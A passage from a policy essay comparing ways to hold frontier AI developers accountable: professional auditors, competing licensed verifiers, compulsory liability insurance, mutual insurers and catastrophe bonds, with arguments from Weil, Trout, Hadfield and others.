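CDT also worked on the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc and examines the case for turning it into a profession. Shared training and a code of conduct could make auditors more reliable, and a professional body could expel dishonest ones. But, as in Stigler's theory, a profession that controls entry may use that power to keep its fees high. An exam in which candidates have to find planted flaws would be a better entry requirement than a minimum number of years at an audit firm.

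### Licensed verifiers that compete

Another plan is to license several independent verification organizations (IVOs), as the FRONTIER Act would, and let them compete. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea, calling it "regulatory markets," and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed an opt-in version. In Ball's version, as the LessWrong post *Liability for misuse of models* summarizes it, a developer that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* also describes a competitive market of expert-led organizations.

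California rejected SB 813, a version of the plan that would have protected developers from liability. Under Connecticut's more modest pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

Supporters argue that private experts know more than officials and can update their standards faster than a legislature. Weil accepts this but expects competition to reward leniency, as it did with the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that a legal shield makes developers aim for the certificate when they should look for any affordable way to reduce risk.

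Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for ordinary harms. It concedes that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one," but leaves open whether there should be a single verifier. The concession is sensible, since reputation does more to keep inspectors strict when their clients come voluntarily. A single compulsory verifier would have no rival to undercut its standards, but the government would have to set its fees.

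### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

Weil would replace the hired verifier with an insurer. The law would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer's safety before setting a price. It could hire the same specialists as a verifier, but it would have to pay the claims if it misjudged the risk.

This could make a developer more careful. For example, suppose an insurer covers a company for $1 billion and estimates a 1 percent yearly chance of having to pay it all.

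Expected claims = $1 billion × 1% = $10 million a year

The premium will be somewhat above $10 million. If better security cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, expected claims fall to $5 million, so the developer can save about $5 million a year on premiums. The insurer can also refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixes a fault.

Weil supports the idea with the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that wanted honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and he thinks this still works because buyers want products that won't hurt them. Much of the danger from AI falls on people who are not customers, so buyers would not demand the same care. Cristian Trout, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, adds that fire insurance can correct a problem homeowners can't. Fireproofing one house also protects the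 neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection.

The most difficult objection is that insurance prices won't reflect the full cost of the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion can lose only 1 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, so the other 99 percent will not affect its price. Weil accepts this, and he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for extreme risks. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Finally, he argues that measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for hacking and escapes, but less so for a customer who quietly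 uses a model to design a weapon.

Insurers may also know too little to set a price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see how their customers run AI systems or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' defenses. Weil replies that insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a history of losses, and that they would charge secretive developers more, which would reward openness. His examples show that insurers will cover new risks, but CSIS asks whether the policies make anybody safer.

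Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds mixed evidence on whether insurers reduce risk. Some have written safety codes and paid for research. Others have set prices too low to win customers, or have encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure more than makes up for that. Trout expects the best results from a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes, bars developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, and leads them to form one specialized, jointly owned insurer.

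*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) develops the idea of a joint insurer. Its members would set common standards and review one another's incidents, because each would help pay for the others' mistakes. A single insurer with compulsory customers could easily overcharge them, though the members would own any profit. It could also become a club that protects its members from outsiders. Trout and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows, although Trout says the company did not fund his 2025 research.

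An insurance mandate also depends on whether courts hold companies liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer has no losses to prevent if nobody can successfully sue the company it covers. Lawmakers who want insurers to police AI would therefore have to decide when developers are liable before they set the amount of cover.

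Other proposals deal with losses that insurers can't pay. An earlier paper by Trout suggests a compulsory government program that would charge developers according to their risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular payments but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to sell a minimum amount. The bonds would raise money for victims in advance, but investors might rely on a published risk score instead of inspecting the developer, and somebody would have to be paid to produce it.

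Compulsory insurance is itself a safety mandate that guarantees insurers customers, so it needs the same tests as an audit rule. The exercise Carpenter proposes would be an inexpensive first step. If insurers' estimates for the same AI disaster differ by a factor of 100, their premiums won't yet be a reliable guide to which developer is safer.
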